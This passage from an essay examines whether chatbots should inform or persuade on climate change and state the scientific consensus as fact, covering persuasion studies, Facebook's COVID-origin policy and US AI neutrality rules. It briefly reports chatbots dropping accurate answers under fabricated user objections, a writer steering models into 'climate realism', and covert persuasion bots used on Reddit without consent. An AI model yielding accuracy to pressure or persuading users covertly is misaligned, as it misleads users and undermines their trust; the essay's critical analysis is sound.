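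A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the effect and left belief lower than where it had started. One participant's belief that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour went from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then to 10 after the correction. Outside a study, though, people may never have that second conversation. People were also more cautious about what they would post than about what they believed. Debunking greatly reduced their willingness to share posts supporting the conspiracy, while arguments for it increased that willingness only slightly.

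### Informing and persuading

A chatbot informs users when it aims to give them the relevant evidence, whatever they then conclude, and persuades them when it aims to get them to hold a particular belief. Either can change someone's mind, so the size of the change doesn't show whether the chatbot informed or persuaded them.

Informing and persuading differ in what the chatbot leaves out and when it stops. If a user asks about hurricanes, a chatbot that aims to inform will mention both the likely growth in the share of major storms and the lack of a clear trend in the total number. A chatbot trying to raise concern has a reason to omit the lack of a trend, and one trying to calm the user has a reason to omit the growth in major storms. A persuading chatbot also has a reason to continue until the user agrees, while an informing one can stop once it has answered the question.

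*Just the Facts* is the best evidence that informing may be enough, since belief fell about as much when the researchers told the model only to inform. But they still instructed the model to give counterarguments to a belief the person had just described, so the test is closer to a chatbot answering a sceptic's stated reasons than to one answering a neutral question about the climate.

Facts do not explain everything these conversations achieve. In the study by Remshard and colleagues, better knowledge of which actions matter did not account for people's stronger intentions to act. The model in Czarnek's study also evoked positive emotions and encouraged people to act, and one measure of its success was how much they gave to charity. That goes well beyond correcting a mistake about the cause of warming, since a person could accept every finding of the IPCC and still have good reasons to give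 the money to a hospital.

### Sceptics and chatbots the experiments missed

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, and in the conspiracy studies they had also written out what they believed and why. Many sceptics would do neither. Bago, Muller and Bonnefon note in *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science* that sceptics often actively avoid information containing climate facts. The effects would probably be smaller among people who are unwilling to discuss their doubts with a chatbot.

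Averages can also hide people who moved the other way. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, studied transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiments and found that some participants became angry. "I can't argue with a computer," one wrote. Others said that liberals program all AI chatbots. Wardle and colleagues suggest that such people may have left with stronger beliefs, but they don't show that this happened. Research on whether corrections backfire is divided.

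There is very little evidence about chatbots that haven't been told to persuade. The studies by Chen and colleagues and Lu and colleagues come closest to ordinary use, but neither had a control group. Remshard's team randomly assigned some people to an ordinary chatbot, and it did not improve their knowledge of which actions cut emissions. But those participants were already worried about the climate, and the study didn't test beliefs about the cause of warming.

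Exaggerated beliefs have received even less attention. These studies mostly looked for greater acceptance of climate science or more willingness to act, so it is unknown how well a chatbot would correct someone who thinks climate change will end humanity by 2030. Correcting that belief might even lower the participant's score on a scale that treats more concern as better. The research is also heavily concentrated on English, as *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Schäfer, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out, and chatbots are less accurate on climate in some other languages.

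### Is it right to persuade?

The case for persuasion is that false beliefs about climate change can do harm. Someone who thinks the warming is a natural cycle that will soon reverse may buy a house on a flood plain. Their choices and votes also affect people who will live with the emissions. If a short conversation could correct the mistake, a chatbot that states the facts once and drops the subject might seem negligent, like a doctor who mentions that smoking causes cancer and then moves on.

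This argument mainly supports giving people the facts. If informing people works about as well as persuading them, the extra pressure brings too little benefit to justify its risks. The effects on climate beliefs also fade, so a chatbot trying to produce a lasting change would have to keep returning to the subject. And a benefit to other people is a weak reason to try to change the mind of a user who came for something else, because doing so treats the user's beliefs as a means to a policy.

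Opponents of persuasion argue that it threatens users' ability to make up their own minds. Defenders can answer that evidence engages a person's judgement instead of bypassing it, which is how Michael Hand defends directive teaching. *Just the Facts* supports this answer, because the conversations had little effect when the model couldn't use evidence. But the defence works only if the evidence is true and fairly chosen, and users in the experiments on promoting conspiracies often couldn't tell when it wasn't.

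Scale makes this more serious. A persuasive teacher reaches a few hundred students, who also hear from other teachers, whereas a company can push millions of users in the same direction with one instruction. The company can also change that instruction to serve another cause. *Human-AI dialogue research*, a list of studies by Rand, Pennycook and Costello's team, includes work on HPV vaccination, charitable giving and persuading voters. Defenders of persuasion can reply that a chatbot influences people at scale whatever it does, and that giving the solar theory equal standing would mislead millions too. That is a good argument against false balance, but a chatbot can avoid false balance without trying to change anyone's mind.

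The influence may also be hidden. Bago, Muller and Bonnefon used a language model to rewrite headlines on climate articles so that sceptics would expect to disagree with them less. The headlines stayed accurate and sceptics engaged with them more, but a reader who saw only the new version couldn't know that a model had been used to get past their doubts. Wardle and colleagues describe a worse case, in which researchers used chatbots to persuade members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview without permission. Agreeing to debate other people on the forum doesn't amount to consenting to an experiment with chatbots.

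Disclosure is a partial answer, and it seems to make a chatbot little less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no reliable difference. A chatbot loses more influence when people see it as a political opponent. DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. A warning that it was biased against the person's own party made the correction 28% smaller and lowered trust in AI. People who received the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. A chatbot with a reputation for trying to convert conservatives on climate might therefore become less believable when it simply states a fact.

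These objections are strongest when the user hasn't asked for an argument and doesn't know the chatbot has a goal, and much weaker when the user has asked it to make a case.

### Arguing only when asked

As a middle position, the chatbot could answer accurately and argue for a conclusion only on request. OpenAI's rule against unrequested persuasion is close to this. How well this approach works depends on what counts as a request.

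If a user asks whether the sun is causing the warming, the chatbot should say no and explain why. Doing so answers the question, even if it also changes the user's mind. If the user replies that temperatures rose before carbon dioxide did at the end of ice ages, the chatbot should address that point, because the user has given a reason and invited a response. If they only repeat that they disagree, it can stand by its answer without offering new arguments, and if they ask to move on, it should do so.

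Sometimes a user reveals a false belief while asking for something else, such as help with a letter to a local newspaper that blames global warming on the sun. A brief note that the claim is wrong gives the user a chance to fix it before publication, but repeated attempts to persuade them would turn a request for help into a debate they never agreed to have.

If a sceptic asks a chatbot to "change my mind", the chatbot should try to persuade them, but it must still be fair. It can argue for human-caused warming as strongly as the evidence allows, and it should also mention the real uncertainties.

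The rule should also apply when the request comes from a business rather than the user. A climate charity that secretly tells its chatbot to raise donations uses the same method as a campaign group that secretly tells its chatbot to play down the effects of carbon dioxide. The charity may have better facts, but the user didn't ask for a sales pitch in either case. If the chatbot introduces itself as the charity's fundraiser, people can at least judge what it tells them with that in mind.

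This position's main drawback is that it does nothing for sceptics who never ask about climate change. A chatbot could reach some of them by raising the subject uninvited, but people who already avoid climate news might well start avoiding the chatbot too.

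## What are the arguments for and against a chatbot stating the consensus as fact?

A chatbot that never argues uninvited still has to decide how to word a plain answer. If it takes a factual stance, it says in its own voice that humans are causing global warming. AI companies, philosophers and climate sceptics disagree about whether it should. Some objections apply more to suppressing critics than to stating the consensus as fact.

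### Honesty

The simplest argument in favour, from Anthropic's constitution, is that anyone who answers a sincere question should sound about as confident as the evidence allows. Because the evidence is overwhelming, a chatbot should say without hedging that humans are causing the warming.

One reply is that only a speaker with beliefs can be honest or dishonest. Joe Nalven, who described on Judith Curry's blog how he moved three chatbots towards "climate realism", writes that a model "has no capacity to lie" because it only matches patterns in its training text. If he is right, a chatbot's confident tone doesn't express a conclusion it has reached. But an encyclopaedia has no beliefs either, and readers still rightly expect it to be accurate. The company that publishes the chatbot's answers is responsible for their accuracy, so the argument about honesty still applies to the company.

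The argument also limits what a chatbot may state as fact. It supports an unqualified "yes" when someone asks whether humans are causing the warming, but not an unqualified "3°C" when someone asks how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, because the IPCC gives a range for that figure.

### People who can't check the science

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, asked how citizens can judge policies that rest on research they can't assess. She wrote about journalists, but her answer extends easily to chatbots:

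1. Most people can't evaluate climate research, so they have to decide whom to believe.
2. They do best to suspend judgement until trustworthy experts reach a consensus, and to accept it afterwards even if a handful of scientists dissent.
3. Trustworthy experts have reached a consensus that humans are causing the warming.
4. People should therefore accept that finding, and anyone who informs them should make clear where the experts stand.

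Anderson judges whether someone is trustworthy by their expertise, honesty and willingness to answer criticism. A record of research in the field counts for much more than a doctorate in an unrelated science. Her example of failing to answer criticism is a creationist who says that no transitional fossils exist, and who repeats the claim after a palaeontologist lists a series of them, from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale. Even a listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that the creationist hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

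Anderson applied her criteria to climate change in April 2010, using only Google and Wikipedia, and concluded that anyone with a high school education could do the same. She also considered whether journals were refusing to publish sound sceptical papers. If they were, she argued, sceptics should have been able to produce many rejected papers along with the reviewers' comments, and they had not.

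Another philosopher, Michael Fuerstein, objected that not all scientific claims are as clear-cut as global warming. A web search on supply-side economics, for example, turns up jargon and doesn't make clear what economists agree on. Anderson answered that knowledgeable people ought to publish better summaries. A chatbot could write such summaries, but it could also report a consensus that doesn't exist, so her argument helps only where someone has measured how much experts agree.

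A harder problem is that people's values influence whom they count as an expert. In research by Dan Kahan and colleagues that Anderson describes, participants saw photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. The researchers varied whether the author called global warming a high or a low risk:

| Participants' outlook | Accepted the author as an expert when he or she saw high risk | Accepted the author as an expert when he or she saw low risk |
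|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian and community-minded | 89% | 51% |
| Hierarchical and individualist | 23% | 86% |

Both groups trusted the same credentials less when they disliked the conclusion. So a chatbot that reports what experts think will fail to convince some users, but that is no reason to withhold the information from everyone else.

Anderson's argument also supports naming the experts and their evidence, which is slightly different from a factual stance. By her criteria a chatbot is not an expert, since it has no research record in the field. It passes on what experts have found, and users can judge those findings better with this information. The answer can still state the finding plainly, for example by saying that humans are causing the warming and that the IPCC and nearly all climate researchers have reached this conclusion.

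### Neutrality can mislead

Anderson's second argument draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation. Listeners assume that a speaker includes only what is relevant to the question. An answer that puts the solar theory beside the human explanation therefore implies that the theory is a serious contender. That implication is false, so the answer misleads people even if each sentence in it is true. Experiments on false balance show that readers draw this inference, though the effect is often modest.

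Defenders of neutrality can reply that the inference depends on who raised the subject. If a user asks what sceptics think, the solar theory belongs in the answer because the user requested it, and including it doesn't imply that it has merit. A chatbot can also prevent the inference by adding that almost no climate scientists accept the theory. This is a good reply, but it supports an answer that reports the weight of evidence. Giving the theory equal standing is still misleading, because it leaves out how few climate scientists accept it.

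### The number of users

According to Global Issues, Leona Verdadero, the lead author of the UNESCO study, points out that many people consult chatbots every day on a wide variety of topics. This suggests an argument for stating the consensus as fact. Treating the cause of the warming as an open question is a mistake, and a popular chatbot would repeat that mistake to everyone who asked, causing a great deal of harm.

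However, scale also multiplies the harm of wrongly treating the consensus as open. Suppose a million people ask what is causing the warming, and there is a 1% chance that the consensus is wrong. Stating it as fact would mislead all of them if it is wrong, and giving both sides equal standing would mislead all of them if it is right. Either mistake would mislead the same number of people, so the number of users raises the stakes but doesn't affect which policy is better, which depends on the strength of the evidence. Equal standing would be safer only if wrongly stating the consensus did more than 99 times as much harm as wrongly treating it as open (0.99 ÷ 0.01). For a claim about climate sensitivity with a 40% chance of being wrong, the figure would be only 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4).

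### Facebook and the origin of COVID-19

The most common objection to stating the consensus as fact is that experts are sometimes wrong. Critics argue that confident expert verdicts have failed before and that nobody can tell in advance which current ones will fail, so a company shouldn't build any of them into a product that millions of people consult. They often cite Facebook's treatment of claims about the origin of COVID-19 as an example.

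Facebook announced on 8 February 2021, in a revision of *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), that it would remove claims that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". It put them on a list of "debunked" claims that included vaccines causing autism, and said it might remove whole groups that kept sharing them. On 26 May, 107 days later, it dropped the ban "in light of ongoing investigations". The ban's wording did not strictly cover every version of the lab-leak theory, since a natural virus could also escape from a laboratory.

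That July Nick Clegg, a senior Facebook executive, asked colleagues why the company had been removing the claim "rather than demoting/labeling" it. One replied that the company had been under pressure from the US government and others, and added, "We shouldn't have done it." Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, published the exchange.

Facebook reversed its policy although the claim had not been shown to be true, and the origin of the virus is still unknown. When a panel of 27 experts reported in June 2025, the head of the World Health Organization said that all hypotheses "must remain on the table", including a lab leak, because the panel had not received much of the information it needed (WHO (2025)). Most of the panel's members have since written in *Nature* that the bulk of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin (the article appears on the University of Nebraska Medical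 Center's *COVID's origins* page). The CIA judged a lab origin more likely in January 2025, but with "low confidence" and without new intelligence (Fortune (2025)).

Facebook mistakenly treated an open question as settled. A chatbot whose confidence matched the evidence would have said in early 2021 that many scientists thought an animal origin more likely but that nobody had ruled out a laboratory accident. It would not have had to retract that answer in May, or to present the two theories as equals, which has its own dangers. In the University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025), experts argue that false balance in COVID coverage fuelled conspiracy theories.

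This answer to the objection is incomplete, because Facebook had consulted the World Health Organization and other leading health bodies about its list. A chatbot that deferred to the same bodies might have made the same mistake. A company therefore has to check the evidence for a verdict as well as who issued it. In February 2021 scientists had been studying the outbreak for about a year and lacked important records. Climate scientists have studied the warming for decades, and several independent lines of evidence support the same conclusion. Under Anderson's rule, people should suspend judgement in the first case and accept the consensus in the second.

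### Mill's argument for live opposition

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains an objection that applies even if the consensus is certainly right. People who never hear a true belief challenged come to hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They can't explain the grounds for it or defend it, and may eventually forget what it means. On this view, a chatbot that simply tells people the answer deprives them of the opposing arguments they need to understand it.

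Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side, but not for science. He thought people understand why the Earth goes round the sun only if they know why the rival theory fails. By the same reasoning, someone who accepts human-caused warming but can't say why the sun isn't responsible doesn't really understand it. Mill also wanted people to hear objections from those who believe them, in their most persuasive form.

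John Stuart Mill expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved, and thought this a good thing. He worried, though, that people would lose the practice of defending what they believed, so he wanted teachers to find a way to make the difficulties of a question as vivid as if an opponent were pressing them. A chatbot is well suited to that job. It can say that humans are causing global warming, then play a determined sceptic for a user who wants to practise answering one.

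It is an imperfect substitute, because the chatbot doesn't believe the sceptic's case and many users will never ask for it. But giving both positions equal standing wouldn't satisfy Mill either, because someone who reads two short summaries and is told that "scientists disagree" hasn't found out why one of the explanations fails.

### The sceptics' complaint of bias

Nalven's essay gives the fullest version of the sceptics' own case:

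1. Language models repeat what dominates their training text, without checking it.
2. On climate, that text treats the IPCC as the authority, takes it for granted that uncertainty calls for caution, and treats "climate realism" as fringe.
3. When a chatbot states the consensus as fact, it is therefore presenting one paradigm's assumptions as neutral.

Nalven first asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude what mainly drives climate change and how certain the answer is. All three firmly attributed it to human activity. He then gave them a magazine article, the US Energy Department's 2025 report and two of his own essays, and all three adopted the language of climate realism. Claude wrote a 4,000-word statement of the position, which Nalven used to get the other two models to adopt it too. The change would not carry over to any of the models' conversations with other users.

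Nalven concedes that this "proves nothing about truth", since a model would also learn that the universe rests on a turtle if its training data included that claim. This weakens his conclusion, because if models repeat whatever they are trained on, their agreement with the IPCC is evidence neither that the IPCC is right nor that the models are biased. The evidence for human-caused warming doesn't depend on any chatbot's training data. Nalven says the training text favours the IPCC for reasons other than scientific merit, but he declines to discuss the merit. He therefore can't rule out the simplest explanation, that most researchers who studied the question reached the same answer.

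His proposals are more moderate than his complaint. He wants chatbots to label how confident each claim is, and he wants developers to include scientific dissent in training data in proportion to its share of the peer-reviewed literature. He says this doesn't mean giving fringe theories equal weight. Dissent about the cause of the warming would get a share of about 0.3%, by the higher estimate from the Lynas sample, while dissent about climate sensitivity or future damage would get more.

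Nalven's criticism of the "99% consensus" that chatbots often quote is also fair, because that figure counts papers that take no position on the cause of climate change. "Nearly all climate scientists" is a safer phrase. His demand for confidence labels is reasonable too, since some language models have described climate impacts with more certainty than the IPCC does.

Other sceptics saw the UNESCO study as an attempt to police opinion. Pirate's Cove's *UN Has Hissy Fit Over AI Giving Wrongthink Answers On Climate Doom* (2026) quotes the right-wing site Breitbart as saying UNESCO complained that chatbots were too willing to abandon "climate change dogma". The blogger, William Teach, adds sarcastically, "How dare anything give a non-approved answer based on science!" Worrall (2026) makes the same complaint in the headline of a post on the popular sceptic site Watts Up With That, *United Nations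 Complains AI Models are Not Adhering to their Climate Brainwashing*.

However, the models changed their answers in response to empty or fabricated objections from simulated users, not scientific evidence. A model that does this would probably also change its answers for a user who insisted that humanity will die out by 2030, and sceptics would not consider that open-minded.

Teach has a better point about who evaluates the chatbots. UNESCO wants independent evaluation of AI systems that provide important climate information, but Teach suspects that the "independent" evaluators would all come from one side. If the evaluators published their questions and marking criteria, sceptics could check the evaluations themselves.

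### A few companies and the same answer

Nalven also objects to how much control a few companies have over what chatbots tell people, and Anthropic's constitution includes a similar concern about pushing many users in one direction. The premise is that societies catch mistakes partly because people get their information from different places. If a few companies answer a large share of people's questions and all state the same finding as fact, a mistake they share could go uncorrected for a long time.

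Giving fringe positions equal standing would also standardise opinion, around the idea that the question is open. The objection also confuses two kinds of diversity. Anderson, drawing on other philosophers of science, argues that research benefits when investigators differ in their methods, evidence and ways of thinking. Agreement among such a varied group is stronger evidence that the answer is right. Disagreement among people who have not studied the evidence does much less to expose mistakes.

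The objection is stronger when scientists rely on chatbots. If researchers everywhere asked similar models which explanation of an open problem was most promising and got the same answer, they might neglect the alternatives. That is a reason for chatbots to mention rival hypotheses on unsettled questions such as climate sensitivity. It applies much less to the cause of the warming, because researchers agreed on that long before they had chatbots.

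### From physics to policy

Many sceptics suspect that a chatbot that states climate science as fact will soon take political positions too. They argue that climate science and climate policy are closely linked in the text that models learn from, so a model that answers scientific questions with authority will answer policy questions in the same tone. Users would then receive political opinions presented as findings.

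ChatGPT has mixed policy with fact, as when it said that "urgent action is required", a remark reported by Scientific American. Nalven accuses it of the same thing, but his own example is less convincing. The passage he quotes says only that scientists agree about the human influence on the climate, and it recommends no policy. He also faults ChatGPT for not separating firm observations from uncertain projections, although he hadn't asked about the future.

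Breitbart's account of the UNESCO study also confuses factual questions with policy preferences. It says the chatbots retreated from "the climate movement's policy preferences" under questioning, and cites the low score on combined policies. But the questions in that test were about what the policies would do, not whether anyone should adopt them. The study does, however, refer to "meaningful climate action", which assumes a goal that some readers don't share.

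A chatbot should keep questions about the cause of warming separate from questions about policy, as Teach does. He supposes for the sake of argument that humans caused the warming, then asks why the proposed remedies involve so many taxes and so much loss of freedom. A chatbot can answer him by stating the cause as fact and setting out the arguments about taxes without taking a side. The risk that it will drift into recommending policy doesn't justify being vague about the cause, but developers should test for it by checking whether answers about the cause contain recommendations nobody asked for.

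### Will sceptics go elsewhere?

The last objection is that sceptics may stop using a chatbot that contradicts them. Anderson reports that people tend to choose news and websites that confirm what they already think. If they choose chatbots the same way, sceptics will switch to one that agrees with them, and they may end up worse informed than if the first chatbot had been less blunt.

Sceptics who switch to another chatbot may not find the answers they are looking for. Zeke Hausfather noted, in an essay reposted by Skeptical Science, that even Grok often gives accurate answers that sceptics don't want. But The Nerve reported that Grok also told Global Witness's conspiratorial persona much of what the persona seemed to want to hear, so some sceptics would find those answers.

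Softening the answer also does harm. Suppose 10% of users are firm sceptics, and half of them would leave over a plain answer but stay for a balanced one. The company would retain an extra 5% of its users by giving false balance to everyone, including the 90% who had no objection to the facts. Even the sceptics who stayed would not learn what scientists have found. A polite tone and a willingness to discuss objections could keep some of them with much less harm. There is little direct evidence about how many people would switch chatbots, so a company that softens its answers to prevent this would certainly lose accuracy but might not keep many more users.

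### Stating a finding and suppressing its critics

Clegg's email distinguished between removing a claim, showing it to fewer people and labelling it. Chatbots have similar options. A chatbot can state a finding and discuss the objections whenever a user raises them, or it can refuse to describe the objections at all. The second is closer to what Facebook did, though less severe, because the user can still look elsewhere. Most of the objections are much stronger against suppression:

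| Objection | Against stating the finding | Against suppressing its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Experts may be wrong | Weak if the chatbot's confidence matches the evidence | Strong, because critics are the people most likely to expose the mistake |
| True beliefs need opposition | Weak if the chatbot also explains and answers the objections | Strong, because users never meet the opposition |
| A few companies would standardise opinion | Moderate on open questions, weak on settled ones | Strong, because users of every major chatbot could lose sight of the same ideas |
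| Physics spreads into policy | Moderate, but developers can test for it | Strong, because a ban on "denial" could also cover critics of a carbon tax |
| Sceptics will leave | Moderate | Stronger, because a refusal confirms their suspicions |

A supporter of the factual stance still has to address the last two objections and the one about standardised opinion on open questions. The lab-leak case and Mill's argument are mainly reasons to avoid silence and overconfidence.

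### Three answers to one question

Suppose a user asks, "Is recent warming natural?" A chatbot could follow any of three policies:

- Under equal standing, it might reply that many scientists blame greenhouse gases, that others point to the sun and natural cycles, and that the debate continues.
- Under a weight-of-evidence policy, it might say no, humans have caused essentially all of it. A few scientists blame the sun, but nearly all researchers reject that because the sun and volcanoes have changed the temperature by no more than about 0.1°C, out of more than 1°C of warming.
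- Under a consensus-only policy, it might say no, humans have caused essentially all of it, mainly by burning fossil fuels.

| Policy | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal standing | Sceptics feel that they have had a hearing, and the company avoids taking a side | Users learn neither the answer nor how few scientists support the second view |
| Weight of evidence | Users get the answer, the main objection and a reason to reject it | The answer is longer, and mentioning dissent may make scientists seem slightly more divided than they are |
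| Consensus only | The answer is short and clear, and gives no publicity to a false theory | Users can't respond to the objection when they meet it, and sceptics may think the company is hiding something |

Giving fringe positions equal standing works best in the unlikely event that the consensus is wrong, because users would be the least surprised. A weight-of-evidence answer keeps much of that benefit, since users still learn that a rival theory exists and which measurement counts against it. If new evidence about the sun appeared, they would know what to look for, while users given only the consensus would not.

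The wording of the question also favours the weight-of-evidence answer. The user brought up the rival explanation by asking whether the warming is natural, so discussing it doesn't imply that it is important. The extra sentence shows a doubtful user the evidence, and a user in a hurry can stop reading after "no".

A company could still reasonably choose the consensus-only answer for a voice assistant, where people want a single sentence. The brief answer is acceptable as long as the assistant explains the solar theory and why it fails when a user asks, "What about the sun?" If it instead repeats that the science is settled and declines to go further, the policy suppresses the theory, and Mill's objection applies in full.

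## Who decides what counts as fact when a government disputes the consensus?

The case for stating the consensus as fact relies on bodies such as the IPCC to establish what the evidence shows. In 2025 and 2026 the US government challenged parts of that evidence, withdrew its own finding that greenhouse gases are dangerous, and told federal agencies to buy only AI that is truthful and ideologically neutral. The UN and several other governments took the opposite position. An AI company can now cite an official statement to support almost any policy on how its chatbot answers climate questions.

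### The Energy Department's report

On 29 July 2025 the US Energy Department published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had assembled its five authors, whom the Department of Energy (2025) calls independent scientists. They included Ross McKitrick, one of the two critics of the hockey-stick graph, and Judith Curry, whose blog carried Nalven's essay on chatbots. The department lists three main conclusions:

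- Warming caused by carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe.
- Aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good.
- US policies would have "undetectably small direct impacts" on the global climate, and only after long delays.

None of these conclusions contradicts the fact that carbon dioxide warms the planet. Experts dispute estimates of the economic damage, and whether cuts do more harm than good also depends on values. The point about US policies may be true of any single measure, but it is a weak reason for doing nothing, because every country could say the same about its own measures, yet their combined emissions have caused nearly all the warming. A chatbot would therefore be wrong to dismiss the whole report as denial or to cite it as evidence that scientists doubt the cause of warming.

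Many of the scientific objections to the US Department of Energy's climate report concern its use of evidence. Science Feedback's *Misleading U.S. Department of Energy climate report chooses bias over science* presents the views of climate scientists who thought the report misleading. Other critics argued that its account of US heatwaves was based on a misreading of the Dust Bowl of the 1930s. Those years were exceptionally hot in much of the country, so a comparison that starts there can hide the increase since the 1950s. These critics also said its account of heavy rain used a limited sample of the available data.

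The attorneys general of 21 states and the District of Columbia filed comments against the Department of Energy's report, calling it "rushed". The Institute for Energy Research, a think tank, welcomed the report in its *Comment on the Department of Energy's Critical Review* (2025) and quoted scientists from outside the sceptical camp in support of it.

The Department of Energy's *Notice of availability* (2025) describes the report as a draft and invites comments that might help the department plan future research. A chatbot that cites the report should mention that it is a draft, because "the US government has concluded" is a much stronger claim than "five scientists wrote in a draft for the US government".

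Opponents of the government's climate policy said in a July 2026 court filing that the five authors no longer work as a group and that a federal district court has found the group violated federal transparency laws. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, the blogger Menton (2026) quotes the filing to criticise it. The ruling is a good reason to distrust the way the department took advice, but it doesn't show that anything in the report is false.

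### The reversal of the endangerment finding

In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that six greenhouse gases together endanger the health and welfare of current and future generations. This "endangerment finding" gave the agency a legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles. In the summer of 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw it.

The proposal prompted the National Academies to review the evidence gathered since 2009. *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (National Academies, 2025) concluded that the finding "was accurate, has stood the test of time", and now has stronger support. Researchers had also discovered risks that were not apparent in 2009. In their press release, the National Academies (2025) called the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute".

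The EPA withdrew the finding anyway on 12 February 2026. One of its reasons was that regulating emissions from vehicles would be "futile". According to the July court filing, the EPA had based this argument on the Energy Department's draft when it proposed the change, but in the final rule it said that it was not relying on the draft and substituted its own new analysis. The filing comes from the agency's opponents, but if it is accurate, the claim that the five scientists' report overturned the finding contradicts the EPA's own account.

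An endangerment finding also combines science with law. The Supreme Court has called it a "scientific judgment" about whether emissions contribute to climate change. But US courts let the EPA act on evidence of potential harm, and accept less certainty when the hazard is more serious. This is a legal version of inductive risk. An administration can therefore reach a different result by reading the law or weighing the risks differently, without new evidence about the atmosphere.

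Massachusetts, California and other states challenged the repeal in court within a week, on 19 March, and the case was still pending on 19 November, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026). In June, environmental and public health groups sued over the procedure the EPA had used (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). The court has moved slowly, setting deadlines in April for preliminary motions but not for the main arguments, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026). In July, about 20 states, along with several cities and campaign groups, asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the EPA could redo its futility analysis. Menton, who supports the repeal, suspects the challengers of delaying the case until a new president can reverse the repeal in 2029.

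Suppose a user asks, "Has the US government decided that greenhouse gases are harmless?" An accurate answer is that the EPA withdrew its finding that they are dangerous, which is different from finding them harmless. The answer should add that several states are challenging the decision in court, and that the National Academies reviewed the evidence and concluded that the original finding was right.

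### What the US government wants from AI

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in the same month as the Energy Department's report. The plan promises to "reject radical climate dogma", in a passage about power plants and building permits rather than chatbots. It also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to revise its AI risk framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

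NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance on managing the risks of AI. Removing the references would not directly change any chatbot's answers, but companies that use the framework would have one less reason to test for false claims about climate. In March 2026 NIST (2026) still listed the revision among its tasks. An undated notice on the framework's web version describes a new version as "in progress".

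The order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025 has more force. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
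- **Ideological neutrality:** Models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

The order covers only what the government buys. In it, Trump says the government should be wary of regulating how privately sold models work. A company can also meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its judgements instead of removing them, for example by publishing the system prompt.

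Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply the order in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and it expires after two years unless his office extends it. It repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI", so agencies have no example of a dogma. Agencies may ask companies what instructions a model has for questions on which good information is missing, conflicting or open to interpretation. They may also ask whether a company has changed its model to comply with another government's rules.

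In May 2026 the Department of Energy turned the guidance into a contract clause. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Department of Energy, 2026) requires "factual, grounded, and accurate outputs". It also forbids a system to "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The order targets judgements that developers build in deliberately, but this ban applies whatever the developer intended. Suppliers must test for bias, including with pairs of prompts from opposing sides, and the department can withhold payment from a supplier that fails to correct a breach. The clause does not apply to the contracts for running the department's laboratories, where much of its research takes place.

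### What the neutrality rules mean for a climate answer

None of these three texts mentions climate change, and no agency seems to have said publicly how a chatbot should answer questions about it.

Read most naturally, the principles call for answers that roughly follow the weight of evidence. A truthful model would present it as fact that humans are causing the warming, because the evidence for that is neither incomplete nor contradictory, and would present climate sensitivity as uncertain. A neutral model would give no verdict on whether net zero is worth the cost.

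The Energy Department's word "viewpoint" can be read another way. The theory that the sun is causing the warming is a viewpoint in the ordinary sense, and a chatbot that calls it false disfavours it. Read that way, the clause would require false balance. A lawyer could answer that "viewpoint" ends a list that includes "political party" and "ideology", so it should mean a political viewpoint. That is the better interpretation, because otherwise the clause's demand for neutrality would defeat its demand for accuracy. But a supplier worried about its payment might prefer to hedge.

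Prompt-pair tests could add to the pressure because, as with Anthropic's test of even-handedness, a mechanical grader could mark down an honest answer about the cause of warming. The clause also lets the Energy Department decide whether answers are inaccurate or biased, although the department has published a disputed report on the subject. A future energy secretary with opposite views could use the same power against a chatbot that mentioned the uncertainty about hurricanes. The department could remove much of this risk by publishing its test questions and the answers it considers acceptable.

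### The UN, Brazil and the European Union

Other governments and the UN are pushing in the opposite direction. Brazil, the UN and UNESCO lead the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change, which promotes reliable information and opposes disinformation. At the COP30 conference in 2025, a group of countries endorsed the initiative's aims in the Belém Declaration, a political statement without the force of a treaty.

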